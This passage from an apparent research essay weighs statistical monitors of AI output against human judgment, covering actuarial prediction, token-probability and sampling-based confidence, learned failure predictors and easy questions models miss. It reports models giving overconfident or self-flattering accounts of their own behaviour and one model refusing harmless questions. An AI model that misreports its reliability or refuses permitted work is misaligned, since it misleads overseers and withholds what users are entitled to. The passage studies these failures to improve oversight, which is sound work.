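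Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist show where accuracy was lost. Predictability was 0.46, the highest accuracy any weighted sum of the test scores could reach on these patients. Matching was 0.68, and 0.46 × 0.68 gives 0.31, the accuracy of the typical copy. Consistency was 0.77, which lowers the result to 0.24. C was 0.08, so the last term of the formula adds back about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. The wrong weights reduced accuracy about twice as much as the inconsistency did. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call noise in human judgment the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. They may be right about why the copies beat the psychologists, but even without the noise, the copies were much less accurate than the best weighted sum.

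Karelaia and Hogarth averaged these quantities over 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. (The 2008 published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, reports 249 tasks.) Accuracy averaged 0.55, matching 0.81 and consistency 0.80. Copies of the judges would have averaged 0.64 in accuracy. The copies' advantage was largest when researchers gave people the facts ready-made and when the people had little expertise and no chance to learn the task. Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Given the experts' other averages, this adds about 0.06 to their accuracy. The gain may come from patterns that a weighted sum cannot express or from facts that the researchers did not record. Only unrecorded facts would count against the premise that the monitor has all the useful information.

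Accuracy also varies by profession. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* covers 43 tasks and reports correlations from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a category of other professions. Much of the older evidence against experts comes from psychology, so it may understate experts' accuracy in general. Some of this variation could be an artefact of measurement error, which *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews for not correcting.

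### Recht's objection

Recht describes the contest between experts and formulas as a rigged game, because agreeing to score predictions by their average already makes a statistical procedure the best one. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Meehl accepted the consequence. If a clinician insisted that a case was different from those in the table, Meehl proposed counting how often the clinician had been right when saying so before, and ignoring the claim if the table had the better record.

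The dispute is older than Meehl's book. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. He thought the causes in that person's life make the outcome certain either way. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this kind that if every patient is unique, doctors cannot learn from their earlier patients either. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to predict from experience, because experience is also a record of past cases, and a less complete one.

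Recht objects that the average matters less to the person affected than what happens to that person. A company that runs an agent on a million commands has good reason to care about the average, while a user whose branches have just disappeared does not. But before the command runs, neither knows whether it will fail. If the record contains everything anyone knows, the failure rate among similar cases is the best guide for the user too. The objection is stronger when someone knows more than the record contains, or when the score omits something of value. Recht worries, for example, that relying on rules erodes people's skill and discretion, which no measure of accuracy would capture.

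### Conditions for trusting a rule or a person

Recht's derivation works only under the conditions the second premise rests on: few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, scoring by averages and a future that resembles the past. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Language models have greatly widened the range of machine-readable data, since they can process free text such as a patient's notes. The future does not resemble the past for long, so technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems. Recht contrasts these systems with medical risk scores, which may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years.

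Recht's 2026 book *The Irrational Decision* adds a social condition. According to Kun's summary in *Irrational Decision Book Review* (2026), the people concerned have to agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and the measure of success has to be unambiguous and stable. Kun, who works on compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), points out that a clear measure is not always sufficient. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but compilers still depend on rules of thumb because finding the best translation would take too long.

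People can also predict well under the right conditions. The web notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describes the puzzle that experts regularly fail to beat simple formulas, yet other experiments find that people judge very well in familiar settings. Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. These conditions are a much better guide to whether an expert's intuition can be trusted than how sure the expert feels. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive.

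Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients himself.

These conditions explain much of the puzzle. In a 1992 review, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. The second group includes many of the people whom Meehl and his successors compared with formulas. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do clearly better than people when the cues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. They expect the same when the task is almost perfectly predictable and people fail only because their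 attention lapses.

The kind of feedback also matters. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, telling people the outcome after each judgment did not reliably help them, while telling them how the cues related to the outcomes did. Those experiments averaged about 100 trials, so they do not rule out that a nurse could learn a lot from years of seeing outcomes.

Both a fitted rule and a skilled person therefore need regular patterns and known outcomes. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day but never learns which ones did harm has little chance of becoming an expert, and without that information an actuarial rule has no rates to use. An equal-weight checklist or a model of that person's past decisions can be built without known outcomes, but checking its accuracy would require them.

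## Uncertainty estimates compared with people's guesses

An uncertainty estimate comes from the monitored model's own outputs, so unlike an actuarial rule, it needs no record of past outcomes. Researchers can compare it directly with people's guesses about the same answers. This comparison is a first test of the third premise, that good enough statistical monitors exist.

### Ways to compute an estimate

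A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability of the letter the model chose. For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.42, B 0.21, C 0.05 and D 0.02, with the remaining 0.30 going to tokens that are not answers, such as "The". Dividing A's probability by the four letters' total of 0.70 gives a confidence of 60%.

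This works less well for open questions, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. Self-evaluation, which Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, avoids the problem with a second prompt containing the question, the model's answer, and an instruction to judge the answer true or false. The estimate is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". It is more informative than the reply alone, since a model may reply "true" with a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

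Semantic entropy uses repeated samples. The operator asks the same question several times, with random sampling turned on, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out. Take two questions with five sampled answers each:

| Sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
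|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, Australia", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Five different names for the architect of a bridge | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The model looks equally unsure about both questions if we compare the wording of its answers, because no two are identical. If we group them by meaning, four fifths of the answers to the first question fall together, and the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50. A simpler method, self-consistency, uses the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, which is 80% here. Both methods measure agreement rather than truth, so a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" all five times has an entropy of zero.

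The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, whereas token probabilities are available only if the developer exposes them. When Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for *How Language Models Fail*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Claude models exposed none. Sampling needs no special access but takes more computation, since semantic entropy requires five to ten answers per question.

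The confidence a model states tends to be a crude guide to whether its answer is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several older models on 2,487 questions of the kind used in US medical exams. Each model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, usually in multiples of five, and it stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

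### People and token probabilities on the same answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's guesses with language models' own confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. The models are old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 short trivia questions. The researchers took confidence from token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and from self-evaluation for the trivia.

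Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models did worse than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from.

One measure in the results is calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sorted answers into groups by the confidence they had received, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. If people give 90% to a group of answers of which 65% are right, the gap for that group is 0.25. The table also includes a later condition, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence:

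| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people with ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people with ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

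With ordinary explanations, people did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor using the model's confidence (AUROC 0.75) would catch about 37% of the wrong answers while also flagging 10% of the right ones. People's guesses (AUROC 0.60) would catch about 18% at the same rate of false alarms. The model's confidence would therefore catch about twice as many errors as people's guesses, but it would still miss most of them.

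Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, enough for a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

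For the matched-wording results, the researchers kept only the ratings from the same experiment in which the explanation happened to sound as confident as the model's probability warranted. People's AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on these ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65 rather than 0.69, which is still better than 0.59.

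People didn't see the number that the statistical signal consisted of, so the comparison didn't test who combines the same information better. When the wording conveyed a rough version of that number, people made up between about a third and two thirds of the difference in AUROC. Much of their disadvantage therefore came from missing information, which a company could supply by showing users the score.

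Showing people a confidence score helps only if the score is good. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and then advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after seeing the labelled advice when the label suited it (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

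The participants in the Steyvers study were also poorly equipped to check the answers. When they had to give their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A physicist checking a physics answer might do far better. In a very small test of ways to display a model's reasoning, *ReTrace* (2025) found that people judged correctness accurately in 16 or 17 of 18 cases per display, on items that were easy to verify.

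### Evidence from newer models

Later work mostly studies people and models separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. The more they agreed with the model's conclusion and trusted it, the fewer errors they detected. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment with Step 3.5 Flash, chosen because it usually got the researchers' questions wrong. People with access to the model were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. Paying for right answers raised the 9% only to 16%. This was deliberately a hard case, but human monitors are most needed in such cases.

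*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to difficulty, so it changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard tests.

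The LifeEval test controls difficulty precisely. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death and gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the real chance was about 10%. However, models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04 across all the questions, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

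*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested one person and 15 models on the same questions and had each state their confidence in their own answers. The person had a Brier score of 0.105, where lower is better, which was about level with the two best models. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. One tester cannot represent people in general, but the models' scores varied enough to show that a company has to test the particular model it uses.

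These results suggest that the gap Steyvers and colleagues found still exists. Its size for current models is uncertain, because better calibrated models might also write more or less convincing explanations than models did in 2023.

### Confident errors

Any monitor that relies on a model's uncertainty will miss errors the model makes with high confidence. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports the confidence four models stated in their answers to 237 exam questions. GPT-4o got 71 questions wrong and gave 67 of those answers a high confidence rating of 8 or above. A monitor that flagged every answer rated below 8 would have caught four errors, missed 94% of them, and raised one false alarm. For the other three models, it would have missed 88% to 94% of errors.

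Models can even state higher confidence when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o in a narrow task from October 2026, guessing which answer a 17-year-old had written. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, about 88 out of 100, so its confidence didn't help in choosing what to check. A model's stated confidence was a better clue to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

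Part of the problem is that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own and when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly suggested that once a model has committed to an answer, the explanation that follows tends to support it. An operator could therefore try presenting the answer as somebody else's before asking for a confidence rating.

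Training also affects how reliable a model's confidence is. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared token-based confidence in the same small model after different kinds of training. Training on example answers raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut calibration error from 0.16 to 0.03. Reinforcement learning and training on preferences made confidence less reliable. They argue that these methods encourage overconfidence because they reward the model for producing high-scoring answers, not for matching its probabilities to the data. They propose a further round of training on examples as a remedy, but the developer has to do it, so a customer who buys access to a finished model can't apply it.

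### Confidence after a poor performance

People who do badly at a task often notice. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks and judged their own results. In one, 164 people and 30 runs of each of two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. They estimated their total of right guesses before and after:

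| | Predicted before | Actually right | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The people's estimates got more accurate, while both chatbots' estimates got worse. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate of how many it had recognised to 14.

The paper's results are more mixed than Bittel's account for Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which says that only the people seemed able to adjust. In a trivia game with 22 two-way questions, the average error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell from 2.2 questions to 1.4 after playing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 2.5 to 2.1. The people's estimates did not improve. They averaged 11.5 correct answers but afterwards put their total at 9.7, below the 11 expected from random guessing.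 In a final quiz about an unnamed university, Haiku's estimates improved slightly, the people's perhaps did, and the other three chatbots' got worse.

For a monitor, identifying which answers are likely to be wrong matters more than estimating the total well. Cash and colleagues also measured this, by asking for confidence in each guess. On the sketches, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure rests on only about 28 right guesses. Gemini's confidence therefore separated its few right guesses from the rest fairly well, even though its estimated totals were far off. On the trivia, people were at 0.50, no better than chance, and the chatbots ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. An operator with a record of outcomes can correct confidence that is uniformly too high, but not confidence that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

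The accuracy of a model's confidence estimate can depend on whether it is asked before or after the attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success before they attempted a task. All overestimated it, though most models' estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked both before and after. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 beforehand and 0.79 afterwards. Waiting until after the attempt is harmless when the output is an answer that nobody has used yet, but an agent may already have caused damage by then.

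### Asking a model how it would behave

A company could also ask a model in advance how often it would lie under pressure or break a rule. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such predictions with measured behaviour in nine tests covering flattery, bias, lying and misuse of tools, among other things. The 12 model versions included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each test had many conditions, and a good prediction would rank the conditions by how often the model misbehaved in them. The average correlations were:

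| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models thus described themselves no more accurately than they described AI agents in general, and larger models did not do detectably better. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than about a generic agent, estimating harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower.

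The best predictor in the table averaged what other models had done, without consulting the model being predicted. This is close to an actuarial rule, and it did far better than asking the model to predict itself, much as Burgess's table matched or beat the psychiatrists. It is weak where models behave differently from one another. On one of two tests of whether agents follow a policy, its correlation was −0.09. Self-knowledge would be most valuable in such cases, but the models' own predictions there reached a correlation of only 0.11, even when the models could see the questions.

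### Signals in the reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which provides thousands of token probabilities instead of one. It also makes the usual estimate, the probability of the final answer, less informative. The reasoning has already settled the answer by then, so its probability is often close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore took Gemini 3 Flash's probabilities at an earlier point, such as 95% of the way through the reasoning.

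Thoria and colleagues tested which part of a model's reasoning best predicts a wrong answer. They fitted a simple classifier to signals such as the entropy of each next-token distribution and the gap between its two highest probabilities. They compared results from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of the reasoning with results from all of it, in 23 combinations of model and task. In 14 of them, an early stretch predicted failure better than the full text. They interpret this as early commitment to a wrong approach, after which the remaining tokens add noise. In the other nine, the full text was generally best, which they attribute to uncertainty that persists throughout.

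Thoria and colleagues found that early stretches gained an average of only 0.013 in PR-AUC, which reflects how many flagged answers are real failures across all thresholds. Random guessing would have a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate. Choosing the best of several lengths will produce some gain by luck. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, found that information about correctness was concentrated near the end. A developer would have to test each model and task separately to know where to look. Thoria and colleagues also left out some combinations with very high or low failure rates, including two in which the signals did worse than random guessing, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43.

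Agreement between samples was a much stronger signal. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with 15 samples per question from each of three models, agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for signals from a single answer. Combining the two raised the PR-AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 over agreement alone, which could be due to chance. Agreement fails, however, when a model makes the same early mistake in every sample and doesn't correct it.

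### Whether these monitors are good enough

The third premise is partly true for answers to closed questions. On the 5,000 trivia questions, 15% of GPT-4o mini's answers were wrong, and its self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.85. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that withheld 10% of the right answers would also withhold about 57% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the service would hold back about 171 and release 829, of which 64 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 15% to about 8%. That would be a good result for a trivia service, and much better than asking members of the public to read the explanations, but it would be unacceptable for drug doses.

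The premise is much weaker for agents. Most of these studies scored answers against a key, and an uncertainty estimate measures how likely an answer is to be right, not whether an action is harmful or permitted. An agent can be justifiably certain that a command will delete the branches it selected, even though the user never agreed to lose them.

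## Predictors trained on records of success and failure

To build a learned failure predictor, a developer collects records of a model's successes and failures on past tasks and describes each task by a set of features. The developer then fits a classifier that estimates the probability of success from those features, and tests it on tasks not used in the fitting. The resulting predictor is the closest modern equivalent of an actuarial table. Burgess followed the same steps with parole records, except that, if Schuessler's account is right, he did not test his predictor on new cases.

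Such a predictor needs only the task, so unlike most uncertainty estimates it can give a warning before the model starts work.

### Scales for what a task demands

The most thorough example is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. They wrote 18 scales, each rating one demand of a task. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

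Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. As a rule of thumb, each extra level should cut the share of people who could solve the task by a factor of ten. In one puzzle, someone moves Sally's marble while she is out of the room, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

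GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Before the discussion, the people agreed with one another slightly less than that, and they couldn't always explain their ratings afterwards. Zhou and colleagues suspect tiredness was the cause, since 50 questions on a single scale took 30 to 60 minutes. Goldberg measured the same kind of inconsistency in psychologists.

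The ratings help to explain why a model can do well on one maths benchmark and badly on another. One of the 15 models in the study, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, had an estimated ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, which means it should solve about half of the tasks at that level when their other demands are lower. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that typically require only level 2. It got 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where several demands are around 4 or 5.

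To predict individual results, the researchers fitted a separate random forest, a large collection of decision trees, for each model. Each tree sorts past questions into groups of similar ones by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. A new question goes through the same tests and gets the success rate of the group it ends up in, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Each tree is in effect an actuarial table whose rows depend on the data. A full table would be impractical, as with Burgess's 21 facts, because 18 scales of six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations.

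People thus chose the inputs and a fixed procedure combined them, the division of labour that Dawes's results favour. It is less clear how many scales the predictor needs. In the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the six most informative inputs predicted about as well as all 19. In the published version, however, Zhou and colleagues write that no subset or alternative set of scales they tried came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

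### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two others that use the text of the question. One was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they trained further to predict success. The other was a random forest that received word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, averaged over the question. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks that they had held back entirely, and finally on whole benchmarks that they had held back. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

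| | Demand scales | Further-trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

If scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of successes would catch about 55% of failures on familiar tasks, 48% on new tasks and 37% on new benchmarks. The 37% is close to what GPT-3.5's own confidence achieved on different questions in the Steyvers study, but these predictors don't require running the model first.

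*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the demand scales beat the language model only slightly on AUROC and more clearly on calibration. This is fair for new tasks, but their lead is wider on new benchmarks. The demand scales also take far less computing time once the questions have ratings. Fitting and testing the forest took about four seconds per model on an ordinary computer chip, while the language model needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

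A high AUROC can be misleading. For GPT-4o, the word-embedding predictor's AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o got 27% of the questions right in a chemistry benchmark and 99% in one on date arithmetic, so a predictor that recognises chemistry vocabulary can do well on familiar tasks even if it can't distinguish hard chemistry questions from easy ones.

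Differences between benchmarks probably also raise the demand scales' AUROC of 0.84. The predictor would have less information for telling successes from failures in a set of questions of similar difficulty, which is closer to what many companies' systems receive. The study's simplest baseline, the model's average accuracy, gives every question the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. The success rate on each familiar task would have been a harder baseline to beat.

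The predictor was also less accurate for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks its AUROC was 0.71 for o1, which got 84% of all the questions right, and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Models have improved a lot since o1, so a predictor for a current model would need harder questions. Each new model also needs its own set of results. The Illinois parole tables needed updating every year for a similar reason.

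The study also covers only tasks with clear answers. The researchers left out benchmarks that require long answers or allow several valid ones, and they dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The scales measure how much ability a task demands and don't yet cover safety. A request to "clean up old branches" demands very little ability, but to predict whether an agent will delete something its user wanted to keep, a developer would need other features and a record of such deletions. Records of harmful actions are scarce.

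### Surprise in the input

A predictor can also use how the monitored model processes the question. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, start from the idea that some errors begin with a misreading. In their tasks, a model decides whether an expression is literal or figurative, as when "Washington" means the US government or "glass" means the wine in it. A model that misreads the sentence may still answer fluently and with high confidence, which makes the error hard to detect from its output.

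The main measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave a word before reading it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Three more measures cover how widely the model spread its predictions, how surprising each word was after a penalty for spread-out predictions, and how much each word helped to predict the next. A simple classifier estimates the chance of an error from the average and maximum of each measure over the sentence.

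Mi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. Simpler measures, such as the average probability of the words, often caught no errors (an F1 of zero) for the larger models on the hardest datasets. The fuller set of measures did better on every dataset, with the clearest gains for small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

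For larger models, it helped to look at the figurative expression separately. The later words of an idiom are usually easy to predict from the earlier ones, so surprisal should fall as the idiom goes on, and a sudden rise suggests that something is odd. But someone has to mark where the expression is, and users' messages don't come with the marks that the datasets had. The method also needs the model's probabilities for the words of the input, and two of the measures use its predictions over the entire vocabulary. Commercial developers that expose only the 20 most likely tokens supply neither. The evidence so far therefore supports using the method only for figurative language, and only in models that a company runs itself.

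### How people predict a model's failures

Kandul (2023) argues that people must be able to foresee an AI's output to control it effectively, because they can prevent only the mistakes they see coming. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast the models' results, so their study does not directly compare people with the predictor. Other research suggests that people would be at a disadvantage because they judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans.

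In lab experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treated an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall performance. Dreyfuss and Raux call this projection. It distorted people's beliefs about the AI and could lead them to choose poorly when to use it.

Judging ability from a single mistake works well for people. Suppose half of all job applicants are good at arithmetic, and that the good ones get an easy sum wrong 2% of the time and the poor ones 20%. An applicant who gets it wrong then has a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, chance of being poor at arithmetic. Now suppose that strong AI models miscount the objects in a picture 10% of the time and weak models 12%. If half of all models are weak, a miscount raises the chance that this one is weak from 50% to only 55%. Someone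 who treats the miscount like a person's mistake will dismiss a good model. The same reasoning in reverse leads people to trust a model with simple jobs because it has solved a difficult problem.

Experience does not reliably correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own, and they never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses. A random forest, by contrast, can learn from a model's record that it is good at logic and bad at counting.

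People predict AI failures better when the same things make a task hard for them and for the AI. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research in which people could often predict when and how an AI would misclassify an image, and other work on mistakes they did not expect. Poor light, motion blur and distant objects make image recognition harder, and anyone looking at the picture can see them.

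### Easy questions that models get wrong

The most recent evidence on this mismatch comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), in which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Four people tried each original with at most pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four got the original right.

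On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, those five averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91% on a single try to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some of these harmless questions.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right in only 70% of the families. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

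How hard people found the questions was a poor guide to the models' results. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for the models. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed.

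These figures overstate the general mismatch between what people and models find difficult, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that looked easy for people and that at least one model had failed. This excludes questions that people and models both find easy or both find hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates the demands of 16,108 benchmark questions on scales whose levels are based on how many people could solve a task, and higher demands mostly went with lower success. Human difficulty is therefore informative when someone rates it separately for each ability and past results determine how much each rating counts, but a general impression that a question is easy is much less reliable.

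Reading the answers would not reveal most of these errors either. In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so it would look plausible to anyone who did not check it. A language model that labelled the failures marked visible doubt in 39% of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model marked it in 26%, 10% and 6%. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so doubt might be just as common when these models are right. An attentive reader could sometimes have caught the error in the working. The first labelling model counted 132 slips on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models, and in 42 of these the response reached the right result and then gave a different final answer.

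A model's success on one question did little to predict its success on the next, even within a family. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. But the difficult question was often the same for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures in total. Someone who had seen a model get those three right would have had good reason to trust it with the fourth, unless they also had a record of how other models had done on it.

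## Probes that read a model's internal activity

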